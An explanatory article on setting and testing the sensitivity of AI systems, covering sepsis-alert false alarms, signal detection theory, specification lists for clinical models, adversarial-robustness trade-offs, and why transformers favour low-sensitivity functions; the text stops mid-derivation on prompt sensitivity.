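# Setting and testing the sensitivity of AI systems: false alarms and missed signals

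## What sensitivity means and the two ways it fails

An automated detector takes in measurements, text or images and responds to some of what they contain by raising an alarm, changing an answer or taking an action. Signal is any feature or change in the input that should affect the output, given the system's purpose, and noise is everything else in the input. A system is over-sensitive when it responds to noise or responds too strongly to a signal. It is under-sensitive when it misses a signal or responds too weakly to it.

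The Epic Sepsis Model shows both failures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model is part of the medical-records software that the American company Epic Systems sells to hospitals. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

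*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared that version's scores with patients' outcomes at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, so no clinician saw the scores. The researchers counted a score of 25 or more, the level Epic recommends for a first trial, as an alarm. Sepsis developed in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays. The alarm would have come before the sepsis in 650 of those stays, and the other 399 were misses. The score also reached 25 in about 3,830 stays without sepsis, which were false alarms.

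False alarms use up staff time even when they don't harm the patient. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how a nurse at UC Davis followed a sepsis alert against her own judgement and the test came back negative.

### Two meanings of one word

In medicine and statistics, "sensitivity" is the share of real events that raise an alarm. "Hit rate" is a less ambiguous name for it. For the Boston hospitals, it was 62% (650 of 1,049).

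Measurement scientists use "sensitivity" to mean something else. IUPAC's *sensitivity of a measuring system*, an entry in the international chemistry union's dictionary of terms, defines it as the change in an instrument's reading divided by the change in the quantity it measures. In this sense, a kitchen scale whose needle moves two millimetres per gram is twice as sensitive as one whose needle moves one. This property is called responsiveness. The sepsis model's responsiveness is the number of points its score moves when one of its 66 input features changes. That number can differ from patient to patient, just as an instrument's sensitivity can, according to IUPAC, depend on the value it is measuring.

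The dictionary entry warns readers not to confuse the two meanings. *On the meaning of "sensitivity"* (1997), an article in *Clinical Chemistry*, blames a closely related confusion for mistaken ideas about the design of immunoassays, which are laboratory tests that use antibodies to measure a substance. Many investigators had wrongly assumed that a steeper response would automatically let them detect smaller amounts. The article concludes that the slope of the response does not indicate how well an instrument performs, and that chemists should stop defining sensitivity as that slope. This seems too strong for learned systems. When a language model abandons a correct answer because a user expressed doubt, no alarm is involved, and the problem is entirely how much the model's answer changes.

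### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A detector that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. These are the Boston counts, with the second row worked out from the rates that Tuttle and colleagues report:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 650 (hits) | 399 (misses) | 1,049 |
| No sepsis | about 3,830 (false alarms) | about 27,070 (correct rejections) | 30,902 |
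| Total | about 4,480 | about 27,470 | 31,951 |

The hit rate is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 650/1,049, or 62%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that raise an alarm, 3,830/30,902, or 12.4%. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real events, 650/4,480, or 14.5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real events, 1,049/31,951, or 3.3%.

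A false-alarm rate of 12.4% sounds tolerable, and a precision of 14.5% means roughly six false alarms for every true one. The two figures describe the same alarms. They come apart because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by about 29 to 1, so a small share of the larger group swamps a large share of the smaller one. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

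precision = H·b / (H·b + F·(1 − b)).

On a ward where 10% of patients developed sepsis, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 36%.

The share of all cases that a system gets right is close to useless here. The sepsis model is right in about 87% of stays, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right in 97% of them and miss every case of sepsis.

The rates also depend on what counts as a case. The table counts each hospital stay once. Tuttle and colleagues also counted each hour of a stay separately, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By that count, precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They think counting by stay makes the model look better than it is. It ignores early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis, and half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which left little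 time for a false alarm.

### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory explains why a detector both raises false alarms and misses signals. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, psychologists took it up to study perception, and David Green and John Swets wrote the classic textbook on it in 1966. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with the pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures between 10 and 50. The pressures in each group form a bell curve, and the curves overlap between 10 and 40. A reading of 45 can only mean glaucoma, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye, however carefully it is taken.

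The doctor therefore has to pick a threshold, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as positive. The hit rate is the share of the area under the glaucoma curve that lies to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the healthy curve. Lowering the threshold to 20 increases both rates, so the doctor finds more glaucoma but also alarms more healthy people. Raising it decreases both rates, so moving the threshold can't reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

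Swets and colleagues use mammography to illustrate the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. Suppose a radiologist acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. The lower threshold would then detect cancer in 15 more of every 100 women who have it, but give a worrying result to 30 more of every 100 who don't.

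To reduce both errors, the curves themselves have to move apart or become narrower. Discriminability is the name for how well the scores separate events from non-events, whatever the threshold. Its standard measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, on the assumption that both curves are normal distributions with the same spread. One can compute it from the two rates alone:

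d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates the use of d′ with two people who take a test in which they say whether they have seen a face before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. The first person has the higher percentage correct, 84 to 74, but d′ is 2 for both. Their memories are equally good, and they differ only in how much familiarity they require before saying yes. The mammography figures also give similar values of d′: 1.68 for 80% and 20%, and 1.64 for 95% and 50%. Both pairs could very nearly come from one radiologist with one level of skill using two different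 thresholds.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the threshold is so strict that the detector never raises an alarm, to the upper right, where it always does. Changing the threshold moves the detector to another point on the same curve, whereas changing its discriminability produces a different curve. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, which is how many times more probable a score at the threshold is if the event is real than if it is not. In the glaucoma example, the ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one half at 20.

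The area under the ROC curve measures discriminability on a scale from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. Wixted recommends it for applied work because it does not rely on the equal-spread assumption behind d′, which real data often do not meet. Where the assumption holds, the area is Φ(d′/√2), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The Boston rates give a d′ of about 1.46 and an area of 0.85. The measured area was 0.86, so two bell curves describe the sepsis score fairly well when one counts by hospital stay.

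The second version of the sepsis model separates patients with sepsis from those without it better than the first version did. Wong and colleagues compared the two at four American health systems, over 227,091 hospital encounters, and set each threshold so that the hit rate was 60%. At that hit rate, precision ranged from 7% to 14% for the old version and from 13% to 26% for the new one. The area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. With the new version, staff at these hospitals could have fewer false alarms without more misses, which they could not have achieved by adjusting the old version's threshold.

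The same study shows that a threshold score means little by itself, because its effect varies between health systems and between groups of patients. The score that produced a 60% hit rate was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. Even within the Boston hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues found that a threshold of 25 gave a hit rate of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8% among patients under 34, compared with 67% and 32% among those over 69. The model in effect flagged older patients more readily, and it was also worse at telling cases from non-cases among them, with an area under the curve of 0.75 compared with 0.87 for the younger group.

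### How responsiveness and detection are linked

Suppose that an event raises a detector's score by a points on average, and that noise scatters the score with a standard deviation of b points. Then d′ is a/b. Doubling the detector's responsiveness to everything doubles both a and b, so d′ stays the same. If nobody adjusts the threshold, the larger scores produce more hits and more false alarms, just as a lower threshold would. To improve detection, a designer has to raise a relative to b, by making the system more responsive to the signal in particular or less responsive to the noise.

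In *The Effect of Catecholamines on Performance*, Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen examine how stimulant drugs, which make brain cells respond more strongly to their inputs, could improve people's attention. They show that making a single artificial neuron more responsive doesn't change its best achievable performance, as long as its response always rises with the input. All scores stay in their original order, so every threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new scale with the same hits and false alarms.

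More noise further down the line changes the answer. If a later stage adds noise with a standard deviation of c, and g is the factor by which the first stage amplifies its input, then

d′ = g·a / √(g²·b² + c²),

which does grow with g. With a = 2 and b = c = 1, tripling the amplification lifts d′ from 1.41 to 1.90. It can never pass 2, the value of a/b, because amplification protects the signal only from noise that enters afterwards. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues saw the effect in a small simulated network that had to spot repeated letters in a stream. Raising the responsiveness of its units by 10% cut misses from 13.0% to 6.6% and left false alarms almost where they were, at 0.78% against 0.75%. They had tuned the noise and the threshold beforehand to match human performance, so the starting figures prove nothing. The improvement is the finding, and it resembles the one in people who took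 the stimulant methylphenidate, whose misses fell from 11.7% to 5.5%.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of sepsis, about thirty of them develop it. A model that gave every Boston patient a 3.3% chance would be well calibrated overall but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The Epic score, by contrast, ranks patients fairly well when measured by hospital stay, but it is not a probability. A doctor who read a score of 25 as "25%" would expect at least a quarter of the flagged patients to develop sepsis, but about one in seven did.

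Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, draw the same distinction for the confidence scores that AI models attach to their answers. They write that developers can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but that better discrimination typically requires changing the model's architecture or training. Such rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot change the ROC curve.

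### Signal and noise depend on the purpose

All these rates depend on someone having decided which cases count as events. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) leaves that decision to an oracle, a source of correct answers such as a human judge. A change to an image is "semantic" if it changes the oracle's answer and "nuisance" if it does not. A classifier is too sensitive when a nuisance change alters its output, and too invariant when a semantic change does not.

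They found that image classifiers fail in both directions. To show the excess invariance, they built a network that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined the class scores of one photograph with all the remaining values from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. A person would call that a gross error, but only because people and the network's designers agree on what the categories are for.

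Whether an alarm is an error can depend on its purpose. Banner Health, a hospital system based in Phoenix, built a sepsis alert that was poor at finding sepsis. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Algorithm Accidentally Predicted Which Hospital Patients Were Most Likely To Die*, it was good at identifying patients who were much sicker than average, whatever the cause. An alarm for a gravely ill patient without sepsis is a false alarm if the purpose is to start sepsis treatment, but a hit if the purpose is to send a doctor to the patients who most need one.

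The response to an alarm matters in the same way. Scientific American describes an emergency nurse in Nevada, Adam Hart, whose charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids after a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman. Hart then saw that she had a dialysis catheter. This meant her kidneys might be unable to clear the extra fluid, which affects whether to give the standard treatment even if the diagnosis stays the same.

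No single sensitivity setting is therefore right for every use, even of one detector with one ROC curve. Swets and colleagues point out that a clinic where most patients have glaucoma should set a lenient threshold, and a screening programme for people without symptoms a stricter one. They give a formula that calculates the best threshold from the base rate and the harms and benefits of each outcome. The harms of false alarms include taking up the attention of the people who answer them, who may stop responding if there are too many.

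## Deciding which changes in the input should matter

Once the purpose is settled, the people building a system can list which changes to its input count as noise and which as signal, and state the direction in which each signal should move the output. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose a list of this kind for models that predict death, deterioration or sepsis in intensive care. Each of its 12 entries pairs a change to a patient's record with a rule about the predicted risk. If f(x) is the risk for the original record and f(x′) the risk for the changed one, the rule takes one of three forms:

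- the risk must not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − 0.01
- the risk must not rise: f(x′) ≤ f(x) + 0.01
- the risk must stay the same: |f(x′) − f(x)| < 0.05

The small allowances stop trivial differences from counting as failures. Rules like these are useful because testers can apply them without knowing the right answer for any one patient. Doctors may not know whether a risk of 0.31 is correct, but they can agree that it shouldn't fall when the patient's oxygen level falls.

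### A specification for a model that reads vital signs

The table below applies the idea to an imagined model that reads a ward patient's vital signs and estimates the risk of deterioration over the next day. The rows on the unit code, falling oxygen, fast breathing, and heart rate with blood pressure are adapted from Wu and colleagues. The others were added for illustration. In each row, nothing else in the record changes.

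| Change in the input | Required change in the risk score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same readings arrive with renamed columns, or with temperature in Fahrenheit and labelled as such | None | The patient's condition is the same |
| The finger sensor slips off: the oxygen reading drops to zero and the pulse trace vanishes | None, but staff get an equipment warning | The reading no longer describes the patient |
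| The code for the hospital unit changes | None | The code is administrative |
| Oxygen saturation falls from 96% to 91% and stays there | Rise | Less oxygen is reaching the organs |
| Breathing speeds up from 16 to 28 breaths a minute | Rise | Fast breathing often precedes deterioration |
| Breathing slows from 16 to 6 breaths a minute | Rise | Breathing may be failing |
| Heart rate rises while blood pressure falls | Rise, by more than for either alone | Together they suggest shock |
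| Low blood pressure returns to normal and stays there | Fall | The patient is recovering |

Breathing rate has two rows because both ends of its range are dangerous, and learned models often miss at least one of them. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) took the records of intensive-care patients who had survived with healthy readings, moved one vital sign at a time into a dangerous range, and checked whether models that predict death in hospital gave a high risk. Three models did so in only 22% to 38% of these cases. Two were neural networks, and both missed low oxygen and slow breathing. The third was a logistic regression, whose predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a single reading increases, so it recognised at most one dangerous end of each range.

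The percentages may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Pias and colleagues labelled every such case a death, mostly based on published normal ranges, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 test cases. Many real patients with one abnormal reading survive. But a risk score that hardly changes when oxygen falls to a dangerous level is wrong, however the case is labelled.

The rule that Wu and colleagues wrote for falling oxygen requires only that the predicted risk not fall. A model whose output never changed would pass all 12 of their entries. For serious changes, a specification should therefore also set a minimum rise or a level the score must reach.

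The row on reformatted records is there mainly for language models, since the point is almost too obvious to write down for conventional statistical models. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that renaming the variables in a table, for example from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed a language model's numerical predictions. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and changes in spacing lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did, by several percentage points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models affected.

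Lists for text need the same care. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six language models 50 programming problems and edited the wording in three ways. They deleted words, which they expected to be mostly harmless. They swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", which should have changed the answer. They also replaced a common term with an obscure one, and left open whether this should matter. They then ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original problem. After the decisive swaps, 46% of the programs still passed, so the models were still solving the original problem in those cases. Some of the other 54% failed for unrelated reasons, so the share that adapted may be lower.

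Ismailov and Asanova's results for deleted words show the problem with a list that leaves the required response vague. As long as the function kept its descriptive name, about 85% of programs still passed. They describe this as genuine robustness in one place and as a failure in another. Both readings are reasonable, because a model that reconstructs a familiar problem from fragments may be helpful or may be guessing. Someone has to decide in advance whether the model should answer or ask for the missing text.

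### Why a distance cannot replace the list

The size of a change in the input doesn't reliably show whether the change matters. This is a problem for the simpler approach of requiring the output to stay the same whenever the input has moved only a small distance. Suppose the distance between two records of vital signs is the largest change in any one reading. A heart rate that rises from 70 to 80 when a patient sits up has moved by 10, while an oxygen saturation that falls from 96% to 91% has moved by only 5, even though the fall in oxygen matters more. Giving oxygen more weight would correct that pair, but a patient at 93% would still be equally far from a healthy 98% and an unhealthy 88%.

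Much of the research on this approach concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers usually choose a radius ε and try to build a model whose answer stays the same for every input within that distance of the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define two ways such a model can fail. Let f(x) now be the class the model assigns to an input x, and R(x) the reference judgement, meaning the class people would assign. Suppose the model classifies x correctly, and let x* be a changed version within the radius, so that ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

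- x* is a **sensitivity-based** adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that no change within the radius alters the reference judgement.
- x* is an **invariance-based** adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but R(x*) ≠ R(x), and people can still assign x* to a class.

The first is an over-sensitive response and the second an under-sensitive one. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced invariance-based examples in 2018 without limiting the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because the definition is otherwise too easy to meet. If a model mistakes some 3 for an 8, one could replace any correctly classified 8 with that 3 and count the result as an invariance-based example.

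A distance is called aligned with the reference judgement if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of a different class. Otherwise, it is misaligned.

When the distance measure is misaligned, no radius protects against both failures. At an input x where this happens, the nearest input of a different class, x₂, is at a distance of ε*, and some input x₁ of the same class as x is further away. If the radius is ε* or less, x₁ lies outside it, and the model may wrongly change its answer there. If the radius is greater than ε*, x₂ lies inside it, and a model that gives one answer throughout the radius gets x₂ wrong.

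Too large a radius forces an error, while too small a radius only leaves one possible, since the model might still get x₁ right for other reasons. Because ε* varies from input to input, a single radius for a whole data set is likely to be too large for some inputs and too small for others.

A perfectly aligned distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone with such a distance could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the closest example. The label would always be correct, because an aligned distance always places an input closer to examples of its own class than to examples of any other. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same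 class and to 1 if it doesn't.

This lemma rules out only a perfect distance. An imperfect one may work well for a narrow purpose, such as requiring the risk score to stay steady when an oxygen reading fluctuates by one point. The lemma does not apply to a list of changes, because such a list covers only cases in which people already know the right response and leaves all other cases unspecified.

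### The digit experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. For each of 100 digits, their program searched slightly rotated, shifted or resized training images for a similar-looking digit of another class. It then altered the original to look more like that digit, as far as the radius allowed. At a radius of 0.4, every pixel could change by up to 40% of the range from black to white. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

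Forty people labelled samples of the images. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label. By that standard, the digit had changed in 37% of the program's images and 88% of those the researcher made by hand.

They then tried the images on a model mathematically proven to label at least 87% of the MNIST test images correctly under any change within the radius of 0.4. The model agreed with people on only 60% of the program's images (63% in the paper's detailed results) and 12% of the hand-made ones. These figures include images that people thought still showed the original digit. The model kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, so it disagreed with people about as often as the digit had changed. The proof is valid, but it covers the original image's label, which is wrong once a 3 has turned into a 5.

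An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the program's successful images at this radius, compared with 8% to 27% for five models built to resist small changes. This comparison used only a few dozen images, but the researchers also trained a series of models to resist larger and larger changes, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

Ordinary test scores had hidden the problem. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude features can predict the class. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8. That number can also stay about the same even when the image changes a lot, so a model that relies on it can appear both accurate and robust.

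Jacobsen and colleagues had offered a related explanation, that the usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest of the relevant evidence. They demonstrated this with artificial data points on two spheres, with radii of 1 and 10. Their network classified the points with 100% accuracy, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. A point's distance from the center determines its correct class, so the failure doesn't depend on human opinion. Their method of swapping content between photographs also worked on a standard network that cannot run in reverse, leaving its outputs almost unchanged.

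### What later work confirmed and revised

Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the conflict would appear in other image tasks once researchers could train strongly robust models for them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found it in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. At the standard radius of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the misclassified images, and the researchers concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original label.

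In 39% of the 727 images, the model and most of the people had chosen the same "wrong" class. The benchmark had therefore counted some of the model's answers as over-sensitive even though people gave the same answers. Leaving out the 727 images raised the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three raters from one team are too few to establish an exact figure, but each of them scored at least 21 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals.

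The problem also arises with data other than photographs. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined models that classify items partly by their links to other items, using artificial data for which the true class follows from a known rule. In one setting, the permitted number of altered links could change the true class of 99.4% of the items. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) somewhat weakens the case that the trade-off is unavoidable. Training on both kinds of example together gave the best balance, though the experiment used only 500 examples and one method of making them.

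*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) revised the definitions. It sorts the images within a radius by the reference judgement alone, as Jacobsen and colleagues had done with semantic and nuisance changes. This is closer to what a specification needs, because whoever writes one should classify the changes before looking at a model's answers.

Distances are also commonly used for text. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two texts as equivalent if their embeddings are similar enough. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grant funding. A version that differed by two words but kept the meaning had a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while one with "not" inserted, which reversed the meaning, scored 0.98.

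Embeddings do register negation, although examples like this have led people to conclude that they cannot. A fixed similarity threshold can still let a reversal through, because the distance between embeddings also depends on how many words change, and a reversal usually changes one word while a restatement changes many. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that, in a simple comparison, reversing a sentence's meaning moved the embedding less than restating it did in all 180 cases. When the comparison took word overlap into account, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

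Whether a search system should treat "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differently depends on its use. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes searching for texts on the same topic from searching for texts that make the same statement. Someone looking for everything written about the drug wants both sentences, but someone checking whether a source supports a claim has to tell them apart.

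### Who writes the list

Hospitals have long relied on people to list which signs should matter. The Modified Early Warning Score, for example, rates a patient's blood pressure, pulse, breathing, temperature and level of consciousness. *MEWS++*, a paper on a learned replacement, criticises such scores because people define them manually and choose the trigger values by experience, which leads to many false alarms. With a learned model, people still have to judge which of the patterns it has learned are acceptable.

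Wu and colleagues propose several checks for their list. Each entry should cite a source, such as a clinical guideline, and use a medically plausible change. Two or three intensive-care doctors should review each entry, and the team should revise or remove any with less than 80% agreement, which with so few reviewers means any they don't all agree on. The team should also check in real intensive-care records that the risk moves in the stated direction. So far they have cited the sources and set limits on the changes, but the doctors' review and the records check are still to come.

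One entry in the pilot study of heart disease shows why the review matters. It requires the predicted risk to stay the same when the patient's recorded sex changes. Sex is an established risk factor for heart disease, so a model that correctly gave men and women different risks would fail the test, and a mistake in the list would be recorded as an error in the model.

Judging whether a rewording is harmless takes expert knowledge. *GAPS* (2025), a test of medical question-answering, forbids any rewording that alters numbers or key medical facts, but it allows "kidneys not great" in place of a reduced result on a kidney-function test. A specialist could object that the casual phrase leaves out how bad the kidneys are, which may affect the choice of drug or dose.

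### When experts disagree or the context changes the answer

Judges can disagree considerably about which changes matter. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two language models to judge whether edits to a text had left a property such as its toxicity unchanged. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because one judge was much stricter. For one set of texts, the stricter judge found that replacing the social group named in the text changed its toxicity in about half of cases, although a designer might have assumed that the group's name was irrelevant. The study kept only the edits that both judges accepted, which is sensible for an experiment. But a specification that dropped every disputed change would leave the model's behaviour undefined in the cases that people find hardest.

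A better response depends on what the dispute is about. If doctors agree that the risk should rise but not by how much, the row can give the direction and a low minimum. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether sex affects the risk of a disease, patient records may settle it. The unit code in the table is different. Doctors choose a unit partly by how ill a patient is, so the code may well help to predict death, but Wu and colleagues list it as noise and cite consensus as the source. One reason to agree is that a model that relied on the code would partly repeat a judgement doctors had already made. Data can't settle whether the hospital wants that, so the person responsible for how the hospital uses the model has to choose, and should record the reason.

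Some apparent disagreements disappear once the row includes its context. *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Glasner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with images of a large digit that sometimes have a small digit in one corner. The small digit changes the correct label only if the large digit is between 0 and 4. Similarly, an oxygen saturation of 90% is alarming in a healthy young adult but may be normal for someone with severe chronic lung disease, so the row on oxygen could refer to a fall from the patient's usual level.

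Such conditions multiply quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient give 1,024 combinations, and no panel of doctors will review them all. Kim and colleagues find relevant features automatically by measuring a feature's "contextual utility", which is how much the model's error changes when that feature of a particular input changes. People can use this measure to find rows they have overlooked, but not to decide what belongs on the list, because it depends on the model as well as the task. As Kim and colleagues point out, if removing a word changes both the correct label and the model's answer, the error may stay the same. The word then has a utility of zero, even though it determines the answer.

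## Training a model to respond to those changes and no others

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until it gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples. Many different models can do that equally well, but they may respond differently when someone renames a column or a patient's oxygen level falls. The examples alone often don't determine which of these models training will produce.

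### Why ordinary training goes wrong

Models often respond to the wrong changes because they have learned a feature that predicts the label in the training set but has little to do with it elsewhere. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then measured how strongly its internal representation depended on each word. In a review that praised a "well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", human raters gave "well-made" the strongest sentiment. The classifier responded most to "friendship" and not at all to "well-made", probably because films about friendship had received good reviews in the training data.

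Which feature a model learns also depends on its design. Almost all language models are transformers, networks that let every part of the input influence every other part directly. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer on artificial data that could be classified perfectly by either of two rules. Each example contained three copies of a special token found only in its class, and five weaker tokens, three typical of its class and two of the other. One rule was to look for the special token, and the other was to count the weaker tokens. Changing one weaker token can reverse the three-to-two majority, but changing one copy of the special token leaves two others, so the special-token rule is less sensitive to single changes. The model learned that rule. When the researchers gave each test example the special token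 of the opposite class, accuracy fell to 0.

In a second data set, each example had only one special token, and the weaker tokens split 12 to 5. Counting was now the less sensitive rule, and the model learned to count. Its accuracy stayed high after the same swap. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that transformers trained on ordinary images and text respond less to small random changes than several other kinds of network. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had earlier linked transformers to low-sensitivity functions, using strings of zeros and ones.

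*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation based on average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all inputs. For a string of n bits, a function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows in proportion to √n. Parity, which reports whether the number of ones is even, has the maximum of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

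Transformers can represent parity, but they consistently fail to learn it on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing such a function must be fragile. If someone nudges its parameters in a random direction, the average squared change in its output on long inputs is at least about

average sensitivity / (2n),

less a term that shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. For parity this is about one half, however small the nudge, provided that the input is long enough. For the first-bit function it is close to zero. Training proceeds by small adjustments to the parameters, so it is unlikely to find or keep a solution that small adjustments destroy.

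Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at sensitivity across the whole range of inputs instead of its average. They count the inputs at which no single change affects the output, and prove that, for long enough strings, a random setting of the parameters almost never gives a yes-or-no function with very few such inputs. Parity has none, and neither does the first-bit function, since reversing the first bit always changes its answer. Random parameters therefore almost never give the first-bit function either, despite its low average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned that function well, which is compatible with the proof because the proof applies only beyond some input length. The proof also concerns the volume of parameter settings that give a function, which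 Kövér and colleagues describe as an initial step towards showing what training can find. In their experiments, the bias towards insensitive functions persisted after training.

Few people want a medical model to compute functions like parity, so these proofs matter less for most specifications than the preference Vasudeva and colleagues found between two workable rules. The difficulty also shrinks when a model can write out intermediate steps, as current reasoning models do. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that this makes the solutions much less fragile. To find the parity of a long string, a model can record the parity so far after each bit, so each step depends on only two values.

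Errors in the training inputs also make models under-sensitive. Suppose an alarm should sound only when three warning signs are all present, every combination of signs is equally common, and each sign has a 25% chance of being recorded wrongly. When all three signs are recorded as present, the chance that all three are real is 0.75³, or 42%. Because this is below 50%, a model predicting from these records is most accurate if it never sounds the alarm.

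Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Trapped by simplicity* that this effect is general. For random functions of many bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true function. They trained transformers on noisy versions of 3,200 random functions, each depending on only a few bits. The models came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the true function. They did worse the more the true function's sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor from noisy inputs. The effect appears only at fairly high error rates, which Peters and colleagues say may not occur in natural data.

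### A first-order account of prompt sensitivity

A preference for insensitive functions is compatible with the finding that renaming a variable can change a language model's prediction, because average sensitivity measures how many single changes affect the output, not which ones. A model can ignore most changes and still react to a few that it should ignore. Average sensitivity also doesn't measure the effect of a new prompt template, which changes many tokens at once.

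Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, relate the change in a model's output to the change in its internal representation of the prompt. Let h₀ and h₁ be the lists of numbers that represent two prompts with the same meaning at some layer of the network, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to y as the next token. If h₀ and h₁ are close, then

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

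The gradient ∇log π records how fast the log-probability changes as each number in h changes. A product of this kind can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so, to the same approximation,

|change in log π| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

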